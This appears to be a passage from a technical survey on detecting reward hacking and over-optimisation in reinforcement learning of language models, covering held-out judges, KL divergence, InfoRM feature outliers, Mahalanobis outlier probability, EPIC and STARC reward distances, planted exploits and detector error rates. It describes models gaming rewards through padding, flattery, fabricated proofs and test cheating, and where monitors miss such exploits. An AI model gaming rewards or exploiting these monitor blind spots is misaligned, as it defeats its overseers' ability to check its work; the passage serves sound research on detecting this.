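The most direct test is to score the policy's answers at intervals with a judge, tests or known answers that training never uses. If this score stops rising while the reward continues to rise, that is a warning sign of drift. In training by majority vote, known answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find the step at which accuracy peaked. In Cooper's experiments with a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500 collapsed while the reward jumped to nearly its maximum.

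A held-out judge misses any error it shares with the reward. Wang and colleagues describe a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A second evaluator that checks only the final answer would also score them equally, even if it came from a different company and was trained on different data.

The judge may also lack the evidence it needs. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model scored clips whose camera views hid the task's outcome. The researchers discovered the problem by inspecting clips themselves, then rendered the clips again. Before relying on a judge, engineers can show it pairs of answers in which the bad one has the flaw they are worried about and the good one doesn't, and count how often it picks the good one.

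### KL divergence and signs inside training

KL divergence takes little compute and needs no labels, but it measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is good. In the table's examples, the new policy is 2.5 nats from the old one after exploitation, 0.46 after real improvement and 0.21 after drift. A limit of 1 nat would catch the exploitation, but any limit low enough to catch the drift would also stop the real improvement.

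The divergence is more useful when someone has already measured where quality peaks in a similar run. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for the two policies that Gao and colleagues compared, despite their different sizes. In the majority-vote run that ended in a constant answer, the divergence jumped when accuracy collapsed. The jump would have been soon enough to stop the run and return to a saved copy, but it gave no advance warning.

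When rewards are computed from the model's own answers, another sign of drift is a high majority ratio, the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. Yang and colleagues found that this ratio reached its limit before accuracy levelled off. It also rose under correct labels, so a high value can mean that the model has learned the answers rather than drifted. Entropy can fall for either reason too.

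A fixed threshold for such signs is hard to set because ordinary training also changes them. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems, its confidence kept rising until about step 100, so a threshold set at the start would soon have been outdated. Their penalty for questions with few distinct answers applies only when there are at most a tenth as many distinct answers as samples. With 32 samples, a question with 29 identical answers and three others that all differ would keep its full weight, because it has four distinct answers and the cutoff is 3.2.

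A reward near its ceiling is a good reason to audit the answers, because the model has either mastered the task or found a way to earn the reward without doing it. Even a low reward does not rule out reward hacking. CoRe's generator produced almost motionless videos under an absolute target that its reward never reached.

### Outliers among the reward model's features

Some tests use the reward model's internal features to look for answers unlike those of the starting policy. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model whose features pass through a bottleneck. With X for the reply pair, S for the features and Y for the human preference, training maximises

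I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how strongly the bottleneck discards details that don't help to predict the preference. A flaw that produces unusual answers should then show up as a separate group of points in this feature space.

Their *cluster separation index* measures this in three steps:

1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters Cᵢ by their features, and find the centre of each cluster.
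2. Measure the distance dᵢ from each centre to the nearest answer by the starting policy.
3. Add the distances, weighted by the number of answers in each cluster: CSI = Σᵢ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ.

If all 100 answers lie in one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If ten of them instead form a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 78. The index also doubles if engineers sample twice as many answers, so they have to keep the sample size fixed.

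When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. InfoRM served only as a monitor in this run, so it can also be used when the policy is trained against another reward. Most of the answers that GPT-4 judged to be over-optimised, for example because they were too cautious or repetitive, were outliers.

Using the index requires training an InfoRM model first, because outliers in the features of ordinary reward models did not reliably indicate over-optimisation. The index also responds with some delay and requires generating answers to test prompts. A more basic weakness is that it measures unfamiliarity, so if raters always liked flattery and the starting policy already flattered people, more flattery might not produce any outliers.

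Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with one that has a natural baseline. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an answer with features s is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The squared Mahalanobis distance, d², measures how far an answer's features are from the starting average, relative to their usual spread. A shift of 3 units gives a d² of 9 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 where it is 3. If the starting features are normally distributed, d² follows a known distribution, and the method flags answers with a d² so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time. With two features, the cut-off is d² = 9.2. The share of answers flagged is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) and should be about 1% at the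 start.

In training against ordinary reward models, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In a test on one model, Euclidean and cosine distances separated hacked answers less clearly. GPT-4 again judged which answers were hacked, so the results show that MOP agrees with GPT-4, which may miss some flaws that people would notice.

### Distances between reward functions

All the tests so far examine the policy's outputs. Comparing reward functions directly can reveal faults that the policy has not yet exploited. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, so it would pass every test in the original environment. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst option.

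A distance between rewards has to be unaffected by differences that don't change the best behaviour, such as multiplying every reward by 2. Another such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. Over a long run, these terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

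Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward R into a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are independently drawn states and A is a random action. This removes any potential shaping. If ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, then

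D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. For single replies, which have no later state, the standard form subtracts the average score for the prompt.

The choice of transitions greatly affects the measured distance. The flawed objective that scores careful, ordinary and padded answers at 8, 5 and 10 has a distance of 0.56 from the true values over the starting policy's answers, of which only 5% are padded. If all three kinds are equally common, the distance is 0.84, which is larger than for an unrelated reward.

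EPIC also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are the optimal policies for R_A and R_B, and J_A is the return under R_A, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ · D_EPIC/(1 − γ).

K must be large enough that neither policy makes any transition more than K times as likely as it is in the chosen set. With K = 10, γ = 0.99, rewards of typical size 1 and a distance of only 0.01, the limit is 160. An agent that earned 1 on every step would have a return of only 100, so the limit can be too loose to be useful.

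Another difficulty is that the standard form combines states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can give inaccurate values for such transitions because they fall outside its training data.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies. Their distances take the form

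d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), with s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)).

Here c removes differences that can't affect how the reward ranks policies, n measures the size of what remains, and m measures distance. One choice for c is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is now drawn from the states that can follow action a, and V is the total discounted reward that some fixed policy expects from a state. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance limits worst-case loss from both sides. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward can't do much damage under the other, and a large one means that it can. The calculation requires the environment's transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies only to that environment. It can't hold everywhere, since no reward can do damage in an environment where actions have no effect.

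*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC distance to compare reward code written by language models with the benchmarks' reference rewards. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods produced rewards about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 method-task combinations and rose in 10. Across these tasks, closeness to the reference was almost uncorrelated with the benchmark score.

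An engineer who treated a growing distance as evidence of drift would therefore have raised false alarms. The comparison also gives little information about states that only a misbehaving policy would reach, because it used transitions from competent policies. Either distance can show how much the objective has changed between an old reward model and a refitted one, but engineers need outside information to decide which version is better.

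### Old opponents and old judges

Co-evolution researchers needed a way to test for progress in populations whose opponents kept changing. Cliff and Miller proposed one in 1995 while studying simulated pursuit and evasion. They saved the best individuals of each generation and tested current individuals against opponents from earlier generations. If a pursuer from generation 100 catches evaders from generations 20, 50 and 99, it has probably made real progress. If it catches only the last of them, the population may be cycling through the same strategies.

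A *master tournament*, which Floreano and Nolfi used with co-evolving robots, pits the best individual of every generation against the best opponent of every generation. It can identify the strongest individual across all generations, which may not come from the last one. A run of 100 generations requires 10,000 pairings, so researchers often test only a sample. A *hall of fame*, introduced by Rosin and Belew, keeps champions from earlier generations and uses them as opponents during evolution, so that individuals have to remain good against old strategies.

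Engineers can use the same tests for learned judges. The table shows invented results from three rounds of co-training. Each number is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's answer to the original model's.

| Judge | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from round 1 | 60 | 66 | 48 |
| Judge from round 2 | 58 | 70 | 52 |
| Judge from round 3 | 55 | 63 | 78 |

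The score from each round's own judge rises from 60% to 70% to 78%, but both older judges rate policy 2 above policy 3. Either the third judge has drifted or it has corrected a mistake that the other two shared. People can find out which by comparing answers from policies 2 and 3, so engineers can use the table to decide which answers people should label.

The test can also reveal hidden progress. R-Diverse's Solver improved on the first round's questions, even though it made no visible progress against each new Challenger.

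A hall of fame for a judge can hold bad answers that earlier versions rated too highly, each paired with a good answer. Testing every new judge on these pairs would catch decay that the current policy's answers can't reveal. But the collection covers only exploits that someone has already found. Archived judges are also less reliable on new kinds of answer, and they may all have the same blind spot if they come from the same pretrained model.

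### Planted exploits

Engineers can also add a shortcut deliberately and check whether the agent takes it. They might leave the expected outputs of some programming tests in a readable file, or give an agent an action that resets its reward inputs, as Metoyer did. Because they know what the exploit looks like, they can count how often the agent uses it without needing a judge.

The test needs a control run without the shortcut. Metoyer's agents did not press the reset often, and the harm became clear only when they were compared with agents that had no reset.

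The same method works for a reward model. Engineers can add padding, flattery or a false but confident claim to good answers and count how often the altered answer scores higher than the original. If they repeat this after every refit, a rising count would indicate drift even if the policy had not yet learned to use the flaw.

Passing a test for a shortcut is weak evidence that an agent won't take it. An agent that never takes the shortcut in 100 independent trials could still take it up to about 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. The agent may also have failed to find the shortcut, so longer training or a more capable agent could give a different result.

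A perfect result on a test with a planted shortcut applies only to that shortcut. A reward model trained to reject padding can still overvalue flattery, because padding and flattery depend on different features. Planting more kinds of exploit covers more cases, but designers can plant only the kinds they think of, and training can find others anywhere in the range of behaviour the agent can produce.

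### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can raise a false alarm on honest work or miss a real hack. The F1 score combines both errors into one number, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector finds). If a third of the cases are hacks, a detector that flags everything scores 50%, so a score just above that is not impressive.

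*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) compared detectors on reinforcement learning runs. An ensemble of specialised detectors had an F1 score of 80.0%. Established anomaly detection methods scored 10.4 to 14.7 points lower, and simple baselines scored between 51.4% and 60.0%. Without its reward-tampering detector, the ensemble's score fell only to 79.2%, with precision and recall both between 77% and 81%. About a fifth of its alarms were therefore false, and it missed about a fifth of the hacks. The developers tested their own method, so a test by others would be more convincing.

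The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a detector finds 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. If 20% of answers are hacks, 80% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% are hacks, about 14% of its alarms are correct.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives models programming problems with visible and held-out tests, reports rates of only 0.7% and 1.4% for some categories of hack. It compared three kinds of detector, including held-out tests and language models acting as judges, and found the judges highly effective. Held-out tests are meant to catch hacks that pass the visible tests but fail the held-out ones. But some hacks failed even the visible tests, so researchers who examine only solutions that pass will miss them.

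The researchers manually reviewed every problem that any detector had flagged, which gives a sound rate of false alarms for each detector. But they assumed that unflagged solutions were honest, so a hack that every detector missed would count as honest, and the benchmark can give only a lower limit on how often models cheat. Planted exploits avoid this problem because the researchers know where they are, but a detector that finds planted hacks may do worse on natural ones.

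The theorem by Moya and colleagues implies that a detector with only the verdicts and statistics from training cannot guarantee a lower miss rate without more false alarms, however much it is refined. The language-model judges in *EvilGenie* can succeed because they use knowledge of programming that is not in the visible tests.

### When a test is used for selection

A detector is most useful when engineers act on its results, but doing so can make it a weaker test. Miao and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance both to detect hacking and as a penalty during training. Policies trained with the penalty had very low MOP values, which they count as evidence that the penalty prevents hacking. But the penalty lowers the quantity that MOP measures, so MOP would probably fall even if the policy had found an exploit that used familiar-looking answers. GPT-4's comparisons also favoured the penalised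 policies, and they are better evidence because they were not part of the penalty. However, GPT-4 had helped to establish the link between outliers and hacking.

Using a test only to choose when to stop training optimizes for its score much less than training on it does, but still biases the score upward. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy all have a true accuracy of 60%, and engineers test each on a different random set of 100 questions. The best will score about 69% on average, by luck. The real bias is likely to be smaller, because versions from one run resemble each other and are usually tested on the same questions. It grows if engineers also choose among many runs and settings.

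Once old opponents kept in a hall of fame help decide who reproduces, the population can adapt to them, and beating them no longer shows that it can beat an unfamiliar opponent. The same problem affects audits. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audited answers reversed the trend. Because the audit labels were now part of the training signal, only correctness labels kept out of the correction could confirm the improvement.

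Engineers can use one outside measure to decide when to stop training and which policy to select, and keep another for the final check. If the first measure has a blind spot, the second must differ in more than its sample of questions to reveal it. For example, engineers could select a policy with a language-model judge and then ask people to compare it with an earlier one. If they respond to a bad result by adjusting the training and asking for another comparison, the human judgements also become part of the selection, and the engineers will need a new measure for the final check.
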